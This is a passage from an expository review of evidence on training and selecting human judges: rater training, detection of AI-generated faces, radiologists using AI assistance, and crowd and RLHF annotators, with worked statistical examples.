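The average results favour frame-of-reference training, but the two literatures are hard to compare. Most frame-of-reference experiments trained novices, whereas the New Zealand examiners and Knoch's were already marking real tests, so they had less to learn. Some people need little training even at the start. Davis (2014) found that people scoring spoken English were about as consistent as working examiners before any training or seeing the scoring guide, possibly because they had heard some example answers first.

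Frame-of-reference training also includes individual feedback. In the sixth step of Stamoulis's session, every student found out which of their own scores were wrong and discussed why. This differs from the feedback given to examiners because it explains the correct score. A student who hears that an interviewer deserved a 2 for rapport because of two interruptions can apply that to the next clip. An examiner who reads "you are half a unit too severe on grammar" still has to work out which essays they marked too low, what they had objected to, and how much to change. The disappointing reports to grant reviewers also compared people's scores without explaining what a proposal deserved.

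Examiners rarely receive immediate feedback, the more useful kind, partly because preparing it takes too much effort, as Attali (2020) notes in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*. Attali proposes having a computer choose suitable answers for it. A shared set of explained examples takes less work, because experts write it once and every annotator can use it. Developers can then tailor the training by choosing which examples each person sees. To test whether tailoring is worthwhile, a developer could copy the equation tutorials and give some annotators, chosen at random, the examples picked for somebody else.

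### Agreement with a standard can be agreement on a mistake

All these courses teach people to match scores that other people gave. In Stamoulis's experiment, the "correct" scores were the average ratings of 193 other undergraduates, so students counted as more accurate when they agreed more closely with untrained students. Other researchers used experts' scores, but sometimes from only half a dozen experts. Thampy and colleagues describe an unresolved tension in examiner training between getting examiners to give the same scores and getting them to reason the same way.

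A course can also improve every annotator and make the data worse. Suppose three annotators each choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, and the majority choice of all three is right about 90% of the time. They then take a course that teaches a rule that is right 82% of the time, and they all follow it exactly. Each annotator is now slightly more accurate and agreement rises to 100%, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 82% of the time. A developer who measured only agreement, or only individual accuracy, would miss this decline.

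Some unusual judgements are also worth keeping. *Guidelines*, a guide for doctors who observe trainees with patients, points out that an assessor's personal emphasis can be useful if it rests on good evidence. An expert in interviewing patients, for example, may notice faults that others overlook. Training that expert to agree with the panel would remove this information along with the disagreement. A developer could first ask annotators to explain their unusual judgements, as the trainer does in the sixth step, and sometimes change the standard instead of retraining the annotator.

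For some tasks, developers can test the standard itself. They can plant errors in answers, as *The BMJ* did with manuscripts, or use mathematics problems with known solutions, and check whether trained annotators judge more answers correctly. Such a check may not exist for questions of tone or contested values, but developers can at least have a second panel of experts score the same answers independently, and avoid training annotators on the cases where the two panels disagree.

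## Do weaker judges gain more? Trials with AI-made faces and chest X-rays

Stamoulis's two groups of students rated equally well before training, so the experiment could not show whether weak raters gain more. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared groups that were much further apart. They gave a five-minute course in spotting AI-generated faces to super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and to ordinary viewers.

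### Five minutes of training

The super-recognisers had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of face memory and matching. The ordinary viewers were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The fake faces came from StyleGAN3, a generator trained to make faces that a second network, trained alongside it, can't tell from photographs.

The course began with six fake faces, with captions pointing out visible faults such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten new faces, learning after each whether they were right, and saw the six examples again. In one test, they saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. In the other, they saw a real face and a fake one side by side and picked the fake, which is close to what an annotator does when choosing between two AI answers.

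| | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained | Gain | Ordinary viewers, untrained | Ordinary viewers, trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single faces: fakes detected | 41% | 64% | 23 points | 31% | 51% | 20 points |
| Single faces: sensitivity (d′) | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Pairs: fake correctly picked | 54% | 64% | 10 points | 42% | 48% | 6 points |
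| Pairs: sensitivity (d′) | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.32 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

(The published sensitivity of trained ordinary viewers on single faces is −0.066, but only +0.066 fits the reported test statistics, so the table uses that.)

The percentages for single faces count only the fakes, so people could raise their score just by calling more faces fake. Sensitivity allows for this:

d′ = z(share of fake faces called fake) − z(share of real faces called fake)

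Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who labels 64% of the fake faces and 36% of the real ones as fake gets a score of about 0.7, but someone who labels 64% of both as fake gets zero, because they can't tell the two apart.

Gray and colleagues tested whether training helped one group more than the other, and found no significant interaction in either test. The super-recognisers gained slightly more in both. By a rough calculation that pools the two tests, their sensitivity rose by 0.16 more than the ordinary viewers', with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. This is more informative than most failures to find an interaction, because the interval is consistent with the stronger group gaining a good deal more, but not with the weaker group gaining more than slightly extra.

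Regression to the mean cannot explain this pattern, because the researchers chose people by their scores on other tests and compared trained people with different, untrained people. But they recruited new participants for the trained group instead of assigning people at random. The trained super-recognisers had slightly lower scores on some of the face tests than the untrained ones. In the single-face test, the researchers also excluded 30% of the untrained super-recognisers for failing attention checks, compared with 8% of the trained ones, which probably left a more careful untrained group. Both differences would make the super-recognisers' gain look too small, so correcting for them would not strengthen the case for training weaker judges.

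Trained participants also took longer over each face. Ordinary viewers went from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds on single faces, and super-recognisers from 2.2 to 4.3. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from looking more carefully. Testing a group that was told to take its time, but not taught to check teeth or hairlines, would have shown how much of the improvement came from this extra care.

### What the ordinary viewers gained

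Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance because fake faces tended to look more real to them than photographs did. Training raised their accuracy to chance, but this improvement would be of little use to a developer, because a reward model can't learn anything from labels no better than coin flips. On the pairs, untrained super-recognisers did better than trained ordinary viewers, so selecting people for ability worked better than training.

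Untrained viewers picked the fake in only 42% of pairs, so a developer who knew this could have reversed their choices and been right 58% of the time. Training removed this systematic error but added no skill. Few developers would know that their annotators were below chance, however, and for those who didn't, random errors would be safer than systematic ones.

The researchers had set out in advance what different results would mean. If super-recognisers did better because they already noticed faults such as misplaced teeth, the course would teach them less than it taught others. If they relied on something else, they might gain at least as much as others, and they did. A strong evaluator is not necessarily strong at everything a course covers. For example, two annotators may differ greatly in their knowledge of tax law and both be new to how a language model invents citations.

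### Whether the lesson will last

Gray and colleagues tested people straight after the course, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted, although they cite another course whose effect persisted for at least 20 days. Better image generators threaten the benefit more than forgetting does, because the course works by pointing out faults and later generators make fewer of them. In earlier research on morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces, a course helped when the images still had blurred hair and jawlines, but another course using images without those faults did not.

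The task has already become harder between two versions of the same generator. Super-recognisers in an earlier study could detect StyleGAN2 faces without training, but those in Gray's study were at chance with StyleGAN3. Newer tools can also produce convincing pictures of particular people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports this result for images of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E. Small screens do not explain the result, because the researchers displayed the images at a reasonable size and barred people from using mobile phones.

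If the faults disappear, this course will help neither group, and only the super-recognisers' original advantage will remain. That advantage may shrink too. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study suggesting that super-recognisers notice that fake faces are unusually average, and a better generator could produce more distinctive ones. The finding that both groups gained about equally may still hold after the course stops working, but it comes from a single lesson on a single generator. Courses for annotators have the same weakness if they teach the faults of one model, because a developer would have to replace the examples as new models make different mistakes.

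### Radiologists with an AI assistant

The other large test examined AI assistance rather than training. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The radiologists could see the predictions while they worked, so they could improve without learning anything. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gave a probability for each finding but no explanation. A current system might produce different results.

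For each X-ray, a radiologist estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. The researchers took the average judgement of five chest specialists as the truth. If the specialists' average was 80, a radiologist who said 65 had an error of 15 points, and another who said 74 with AI help had an error of 6.

Most of the radiologists read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways, with two-week gaps between sessions. The effect of AI on each person was

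benefit = average error without AI − average error with AI

The researchers estimated AI's effect on each radiologist from a limited number of cases, so they pulled extreme estimates towards the average. Even then, the effects ranged from −1.3 points, a decline in performance, to +1.4, with an average close to zero. With so much variation, it would have been useful to know in advance which radiologists the AI would help.

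Radiologists with six years of experience or less gained 0.20 points and those with more gained nothing, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a significant difference to the gain. When the researchers combined all three characteristics to predict who would benefit most, those predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

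### How chance made weak radiologists seem to gain more

Unaided accuracy at first seemed to predict the benefit of AI much better. When Yu and colleagues used all the cases to measure both a radiologist's unaided error and the benefit of AI, each extra point of error was associated with 0.36 points more benefit, a highly significant result.

Much of that link was regression to the mean. The error without AI appears on both sides of the comparison, once as the measure of weakness and once as part of the benefit, so bad luck on the unaided cases raises both. The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Let V be the variance in radiologists' true unaided error, E the variance that chance adds, and β the true extra benefit for each point of unaided error. The comparison then gives

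apparent slope = (β·V + E) / (V + E)

Even if the AI helps nobody, so that β is zero, the apparent slope is 0.2 when chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in measured error.

The remedy is to measure weakness and benefit on separate cases. Yu and colleagues set aside one case at a time, used it to measure the benefit, and measured the radiologist's unaided error on all the others. Bad luck on the set-aside case then doesn't affect how weak the radiologist appears. Chance still adds noise to the measure of weakness, which makes a real link between weakness and benefit look smaller than it is, so they corrected for that too.

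| Extra benefit for each extra point of unaided error | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases used for both measures | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| Separate cases | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.25 |

The correction removed nearly four fifths of the weaker radiologists' apparent advantage, and the remainder was not significant. A radiologist a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three quarters of the way up differ by roughly 2 points in unaided error. The weaker of the two would be expected to gain 0.7 points more from AI under the first analysis, but only 0.15 points more under the corrected one.

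But the interval is also consistent with a modest advantage for weak readers. For at least one of the 15 judgements, whether the X-ray was abnormal, the link remained after separating the cases and correcting for testing so many findings. The researchers also predicted radiologists' error with AI from their error without it, again on separate cases, and got a slope of 0.75. A radiologist whose error was 4 points higher than a colleague's without AI would then have an error about 3 points higher with it, which implies a benefit slope of 0.25 rather than 0.08. In theory the two slopes should add up to one, but 0.75 and 0.08 add up to 0.83, so neither is very precise. On either estimate, the radiologists who were better without AI were mostly still better with it.

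A developer who trains annotators can use the same fix without adding another test if the first one is long enough to split. Half the questions can identify the weak annotators, and the other half can be the baseline for measuring their gains.

### Weak readers who know they are weak

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (November 2026), Martin reanalysed a larger set of data from the same experiment, covering 227 radiologists, and found more support for the idea that weak readers gain most. Martin counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Martin measured the benefit on a different case from those used to measure ability. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.34 percentage points more, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

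Martin then added calibration, meaning how closely people's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated by this measure. Among equally well calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate ones, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Adding these figures to the average benefit gives the approximate gain, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below the mean on each measure:

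| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Less accurate** | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| **More accurate** | +0.3 | −0.7 |

This makes sense, because a person has to know when to accept the machine's advice. Weak readers who are sure of every judgement will override good advice, and strong readers will accept bad advice if they have too little confidence.

Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so most weak readers also judge their own ability poorly, and relatively few people fall in the top left cell. A hospital that gave AI to its least accurate readers would mostly be giving it to people in the top right cell, so the smaller figure of 0.34 is the relevant one for that policy.

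The finding is also exploratory, because Martin did not register the analysis in advance. Martin had helped write the earlier paper that proposed the theory. In a subset of 140 readers meant to match Yu's sample, neither the accuracy result nor the calibration result was significant. When 35 of the radiologists read an X-ray with AI, they were seeing it for the second time. That second look might have helped weak readers even without AI, but the accuracy result held when Martin left these radiologists out.

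The earlier paper has a cleaner design. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. They randomly chose who would get AI predictions on some of the photographs, and measured everyone's ability without AI on others. The predictions raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People one standard deviation below average in ability gained about 1.6 points more than average people, and good calibration again increased the benefit.

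### Why assistance can favour the weak when training does not

Caplin's AI was more accurate than about 94% of the participants working alone. When a machine is that good, the weak can gain most simply by copying it. Suppose a person follows the AI on a share w of the cases, chosen at random. Then

gain = w × (AI's accuracy − person's own accuracy)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and everyone follows it on half the cases, someone who is right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points, someone at 70% gains 5, and someone at 85% loses 2.5. These changes don't require anyone to learn anything. A course can't raise accuracy this way, because the trained person still has to make the next judgement alone.

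The formula also explains why AI might not help weak readers, who must follow it often enough and in the right cases. The AI in the radiology experiment was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, according to Caplin and colleagues, but it did not improve the radiologists' performance on average because they combined its predictions badly with their own judgement. Caplin and colleagues suggest teaching people to be better calibrated, which some courses have done in less than an hour. This would be a form of tailored training, since overconfident people would learn to doubt their judgement more and underconfident people to trust it more.

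Newer medical systems have mostly helped less experienced readers more than experienced ones. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), junior and senior pathologists examined tissue samples with and without AI. The table gives their average error rates, counting missed cases and false alarms equally.

| Task | Juniors, without and with AI | Share of errors removed | Seniors, without and with AI | Share of errors removed |
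|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer in biopsies | 17.4% → 4.4% | 75% | 5.8% → 0.6% | 90% |
| Diagnosis from frozen tissue | 15.8% → 5.7% | 64% | 4.1% → 2.4% | 41% |
| Checking whether treatment had removed the cancer | 17.7% → 10.8% | 39% | 8.2% → 5.7% | 30% |

Juniors gained more percentage points than seniors on every task. On biopsies, seniors had only 5.8 points to gain and gained nearly all of them, so AI removed a larger share of their errors than of the juniors' errors. Percentage points are the more useful measure for a developer who wants the most correct labels, provided that both groups do the same amount of work, while the share of errors removed is more useful for judging who makes better use of help.

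Other studies from 2025 and 2026 give weaker support for the same pattern. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, reports that trainees and non-specialists generally improved most. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, another review, reports that AI raised the share of lung nodules that juniors found by 17.4 percentage points and the share that seniors found by 11. The reviewers warn against drawing conclusions from that difference, because only one study measured seniors and the studies defined "junior" in different ways. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* found that senior residents gained most in accuracy (4.3 points), followed by junior residents (3.1) and consultants (1.6).

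Grouping people by experience avoids the problem that distorted the first analysis of the radiologists. Experience also plausibly matters more in these studies than in Yu's. Everyone in Yu's sample was a radiologist, while the fracture studies included emergency doctors and trainees, and a weak reader has more to gain by following the AI when the AI is better.

AI assistance can also make people better at working alone. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), one group diagnosed its first 15 cancer cases with full AI help and the later cases without it. On those later cases, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that never had AI. A third group, which had seen only highlighted nodules and a probability of cancer, without the features behind the diagnosis, scored 82.4%. So people learned from seeing good answers on real cases, and learned more when they also saw the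 reasons. To find out whether weak judges learn most this way, researchers would have to measure everyone's ability on separate cases before the training, then test them again without AI afterward.

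## Training the people who label AI outputs

Researchers were testing ways to train annotators years before RLHF became common. Most of the early experiments used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers can quit at any time, and employers can easily dismiss them. So when labels improve after training, the workers may have learned something, or the worst of them may have left.

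### Training, screening and bonuses

*Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, a summary Adam wrote for a university class, describes a 2015 experiment by Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert. Workers estimated how many people were in a photograph, rated how positive a tweet was, or picked the odd one out of five words. Some had to pass a reading test first. Some studied examples of good labels and then had to label a few practice items correctly. Others could double their pay by giving the same answer as most other workers.

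Nearly every version of screening and training improved the labels on the photographs and tweets. Workers who had screening, training and the bonus did best. The bonus mattered least of the three, and adding it to screening or training made no significant difference.

The training in this experiment also served as a test, because workers who couldn't label the practice items never reached the real task. The trained group might therefore have done better even if the examples had taught nobody anything. The usual filter on Mechanical Turk admits only workers with 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating, but workers who met that standard did worse than unfiltered ones.

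### Instruction that workers have to pass

A year later, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, built a whole system around passing. They wanted labels for training a program that finds facts in news articles, such as where a person was born or lives. Their method, Gated Instruction, had three stages:

1. Workers read a definition of each kind of fact and labelled practice sentences. They got an explanation after each mistake and could not go on until they had corrected it.
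2. Workers labelled five test sentences, again with feedback. Anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave.
3. Workers labelled real sentences in batches of 20, with more test sentences hidden among them. Anyone who fell below 80% on the last ten test sentences had to leave.

Liu and colleagues compared the new labels with those another team had collected for the same sentences. In a sample of 200, 77% of the facts workers marked were correct, up from 50% in the old labels, and workers found 78% of the correct facts, up from 70%. A program trained on the new labels also improved more than one trained on the old ones.

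Much of the tutorial taught a convention. If an article says that someone works in Chicago, most readers would guess that they live there, but the official guidelines count that guess as an error. Workers who read well could still break this rule if they had never heard of it. This is probably the easiest kind of weakness to fix with training, because workers only have to learn that the rule exists.

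But the method both trained workers and removed some of them, and Liu and colleagues did not test the two separately or report how many workers they removed. Removal alone can raise average accuracy substantially. Suppose training has no effect, half the workers are right 60% of the time, and half are right 90% of the time, so the average is 75%. If everyone must get at least three of five questions right and then at least eight of another ten, about 11% of the weak workers and 92% of the strong ones will remain, and their average accuracy will be 87%.

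The other team had also removed workers who failed too many test questions, so the comparison was between two screened groups. The teams used different workers, instructions, tests and pay, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gain.

### Worked examples and other workers' answers

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reported enough about who quit to partly separate the effect of learning from the effect of workers dropping out. Workers answered difficult questions that took several web searches, and wrote down each step. The researchers assigned 1,872 workers in rotation to four kinds of training or to none, then gave everyone the same five test questions.

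The table shows how many workers finished and how accurate the finishers were. For every 100 workers who started, the number of correct answers from finishers equals the number who finished, times their accuracy, times the five test questions.

| Training | Finished the test | Accuracy of finishers | Correct answers per 100 starters | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 50% | 94 | $0 |
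| Solve two extra questions | 19% | 55% | 52 | $2.43 |
| Solve two extra questions, then see an expert's solutions | 19% | 52% | 50 | $2.44 |
| Read an expert's solutions to two questions | 39% | 61% | 118 | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 29% | 56% | 81 | $1.00 |

Reading the expert's solutions was the best training on every measure here, and the only kind that produced more correct answers per worker who started than no training did. It also provides the best evidence of learning, because about the same share of workers finished as without training, so the 11-point gain is unlikely to come from weak workers quitting. The finishers in the two groups could still have differed, since people willing to read long solutions may be unusually patient.

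The gain from solving extra questions is much less convincing, because half as many workers finished. A rough calculation shows that if the weaker half of the workers who would otherwise have finished quit, average accuracy would rise by more than 10 points even if nobody learned anything. The actual gain was 5 points, so even a moderate tendency for weaker workers to quit would explain it.

Doroudi and colleagues found that accuracy improved least when workers saw the expert's solution after trying the question. This method ought to have done better, because it combines practice with a good example, and practice with feedback was the most useful part of rater training. To find out why it didn't, they looked at the workers' mistakes. Many questions had several steps, and workers often gave the answer to an early step as their final answer. Workers who had compared their own attempts with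 the expert's made that mistake least often, but they don't seem to have learned the expert's methods of searching.

The researchers suspected that these workers looked only for what they had got wrong and ignored the rest. In Stamoulis's course for raters, by contrast, the trainer asked everyone to explain their scores and discussed the reasons with them. Developers who show annotators the right answer may also need to ask them about it, for example which fault the expert noticed first.

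Only an expert can write expert solutions, so a follow-up experiment tested whether workers could learn equally well from each other. In the earlier results, workers who checked a longer solution tended to do better afterwards, with no clear difference between right and wrong solutions. The researchers therefore gave each worker one short solution to check, followed by one of at least 800 characters. These workers did about as well as those who read the expert's solutions. An AI developer could train annotators by having them check each other's work, which would also provide some quality control. But an annotator who learns from wrong answers about tax law might pick up the errors. The workers in the experiment were learning how to search the web, so even a wrong answer could show them a useful step.

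Doroudi and colleagues did not choose workers by ability, and they tested all of them right after the training. Their experiment shows that short examples can help the average worker who stays, but not whether the weakest workers gained the most or were the first to leave.

### Teaching people to choose the way the algorithm expects

Training for crowd workers usually teaches right answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead trained people to choose in the way a reward model assumes they do. Anyone who fits a reward model has to assume something about how people turn their goals into choices. If people choose in some other way, the reward model will infer the wrong goals, even though nobody has made a mistake.

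The participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs one point, each coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game. They then saw pairs of short paths from the same starting square and picked the one they preferred. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves made | 3 | 3 |
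| Coins collected | 2 | 0 |
| Points so far | −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 44 |

A person who counts the points so far prefers A, while a person who judges the decisions prefers B, because the driver of A threw away four points by going the wrong way. The researchers call the first rule "partial return" and the second "regret". Both are sensible, but a developer who assumed that people were counting points might wrongly infer from a choice of B that coins are bad.

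In the main training experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to learn one rule, the other or neither, until each group had ten people. Those who learned a rule saw its score while they played, practised calculating it, studied an example and got feedback on practice choices. Everyone then labelled 50 pairs of paths. In other experiments, the researchers showed people each path's score during labelling, tested them on a new game about a spaceship, or changed only the wording of the question.

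To measure the effect on the learned reward, they fitted reward functions to many separate batches of labels. For each one, they worked out the best way to play according to that function, and how well this did under the game's real rules:

normalised score = (score − random play) / (best play − random play)

Any score above 0.9 counted as near-optimal. If random play earns −20 and the best play earns 40, a learned reward that leads to play earning 37 scores 57/60, or 0.95.

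| Change | Intended rule | People per group | Labels significantly closer to the rule? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Points so far | 39 to 42 | Yes | Better |
| Display the score | Quality of decisions | 42 to 43 | Yes | Better |
| Train, same game | Points so far | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Train, same game | Quality of decisions | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Train, new game | Points so far | 10 | Yes | Better |
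| Train, new game | Quality of decisions | 10 | No | Better |
| Reword the question | Points so far | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Reword the question | Quality of decisions | 9 | No | Better |

(The last column rests on the researchers' reading of the graphs, not on significance tests.)

People can learn to label by a rule, at least for one session, but that does not guarantee a better reward model. People taught to count points followed that rule more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their labels were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, because very different rewards can explain the same choices. Their conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward overlooks this result. A developer who checked only whether annotators followed instructions would have judged this training a success.

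The researchers suspect that fatigue kept people from carrying the decision rule over to the spaceship game. These people had to learn a harder calculation and then a second game, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points. Another possible explanation is that the training had less room to change anything, because untrained people already judged mostly by the quality of decisions.

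The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. In each group, ten people made about 500 choices in total, and the significance tests treated those choices as independent, although one person's choices tend to be alike. The trained groups also answered a differently worded question, and rewording the question had some effect by itself. The researchers replaced anyone who misunderstood the game or paid too little attention, so the experiment excluded the people targeted training would be for.

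The choice between the two rules hardly matters for single chatbot answers, because there is no sequence of decisions to judge. It would matter more if annotators had to compare two attempts at a long task. One AI agent might reach a working program by luck after several bad decisions, while another makes good decisions but runs out of time. Annotators who disagree about which attempt is better may each be following a reasonable rule, and they need the developer to choose one.

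### Do annotators improve with practice?

A developer could also leave annotators to learn from the work itself. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people as they labelled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators identified any of 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences.

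Ten of the annotators were psychologists or communication experts. The other 15 were teenagers, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch.

| | Experts, before | Experts, after | Non-experts, before | Non-experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on techniques (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |
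| Intentions listed per dialogue | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Reactions listed per dialogue | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |

The experts listed significantly more of everything the second time, while the non-experts hardly changed. Descriptions became more detailed in every group, most of all among the communication experts. The experts also agreed with each other slightly more, but the overall rise in agreement was not significant. If these changes represent skill, practice most helped people who already knew the subject, which is the opposite of the assumption behind targeted training. Knowing the psychology of persuasion may help people organize new examples.

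Listing more consequences may not reflect greater skill. The dialogues had no correct labels, so nobody could check whether the additional consequences were real. Because the annotators weren't told when they were wrong, the study tested practice without feedback. Non-experts who don't improve through practice alone might still improve with a teacher.

Markiewicz and colleagues tried to measure label quality by having language models learn from labels made before and after the annotators' training. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, its overlap with human labels on other dialogues was 0.521 using the early labels and 0.536 using the late ones. With three examples, the difference was practically zero. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.268 after training on the early labels and 0.275 after training on the late ones.

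Even these small gains have another explanation. The human labels used for the test came from the middle two weeks, and the team had held a session to answer annotators' questions after the first 30 dialogues. Annotators had therefore attended the session before they produced the test labels and the late labels, but not before they produced the early ones. If the session only led them to apply the categories in the same way, the late labels would match the test labels better without being more accurate.

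The annotators were sure they had improved. Their average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and they became more certain of their answers. But on a standard workload questionnaire, they reported more effort and frustration at the end and rated their own performance lower. The researchers suggest that people become more aware of their mistakes as they learn. The annotators might also have been tired after four weeks.

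### Can a developer predict who will be inconsistent?

When there are no right answers, a developer might look for weak annotators by checking whether each person rates similar items consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked two collections of human feedback this way and found a great deal of inconsistency. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and nearly the same request, worded differently, a rating of 0.

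These were extreme cases, but milder ones were common. On pairs of harmful requests that meant the same thing, 17% of repeated ratings differed by more than 30 points. Consistency varied gradually across the whole pool of annotators, and the researchers found no separate group of bad ones.

They then tested whether anything about a person predicted how inconsistent they would be. For each annotator and each type of harm, such as weapons or fraud, they calculated

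inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within that type / variance expected in a random set of their ratings

Suppose a person rates five requests about weapons at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The variance of these ratings is 50. If random sets of five ratings from the same person have an average variance of 500, the ratio of the two variances is 0.1, which suggests the person has a settled view about weapons. A ratio near 1 would mean the type of harm made no difference to their ratings.

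The researchers tested whether race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and several psychological traits predicted the ratio among 97 annotators who had rated requests for harmfulness. None was a significant predictor. A developer who used a questionnaire to choose whom to train would be choosing almost at random.

The results also suggest that who the annotator is matters less than the topic. In the researchers' model, about 51% of the remaining variance came from the type of harm, 11% from lasting differences between annotators, and 37% from everything else. If people label some topics less consistently than others, it makes sense to spend training money on those difficult topics, for everyone who labels them.

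Although the 11% is small, individual differences may still be measurable. Each annotator had ratings on about 23 types of harm. By a rough calculation, an annotator's average over that many types would have a reliability of nearly 0.9, or somewhat less because one request can belong to several types. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that background and personality can't replace scoring people's work, and Callaham and Tercier had found much the same for the background of journal reviewers.

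### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

The less consistent half of the annotators also had different standards, rating requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests.

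Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 verdicts, compared with 11 for the less consistent half. Seventeen is a large change, but it came from dropping half of the pool, not a few careless people. Small panels also change their verdicts by chance on borderline requests, so a fair benchmark would be the number of verdicts that change when a random half of the annotators is dropped.

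It is also unclear whether the new verdicts were better. The measure counts all variation within a type of harm as inconsistency, but requests about weapons can range from a question about museum pieces to instructions for a bomb. An annotator who rates the museum question at 5 and the bomb at 100 will look less consistent than one who rates everything about weapons at 90. Some of the apparently unreliable annotators may have been making finer distinctions, which would also lower their average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

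This makes consistency a risky target for training. If a developer rewards the least consistent half of its raters for becoming more consistent, they may start to rate like the other half. The finished model would then refuse more requests, so the developer would have changed the model's standards when it only meant to improve the data.

Asking an annotator the same question twice is a better test, because any difference between the answers must come from the annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including at least 15 to 20 repeated items in each person's work, and estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost. That many repeats is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but too few to choose people for a course, since an annotator who repeats their own choice 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98% on 20 repeats.

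### Tired, upset or unskilled

Annotators can also do poor work because they are having a bad day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress changes what annotators reward. After a morning of labelling violent or abusive material, an annotator might prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over more useful ones. The stress could carry over from another kind of task or come from distressing material in the comparisons themselves.

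Shared working conditions could push many people the same way and so make their errors systematic. Suppose a rested annotator prefers the more comforting of two answers 40% of the time, and a strained one does so 65% of the time. If a share q of the labels comes from strained annotators, then

share of labels for the comforting answer = 0.40 × (1 − q) + 0.65 × q

Once q passes 40%, most labels favour the comforting answer, and the reward model will score it higher. As with other systematic errors, collecting more labels under the same conditions or measuring agreement would not reveal the problem.

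This is still a hypothesis, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for testing them but have not yet run the tests. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain is about people who moderate harmful content, with less about people who compare AI answers. Developers rarely publish who labelled what, how long the labellers had been working or what they had seen before.

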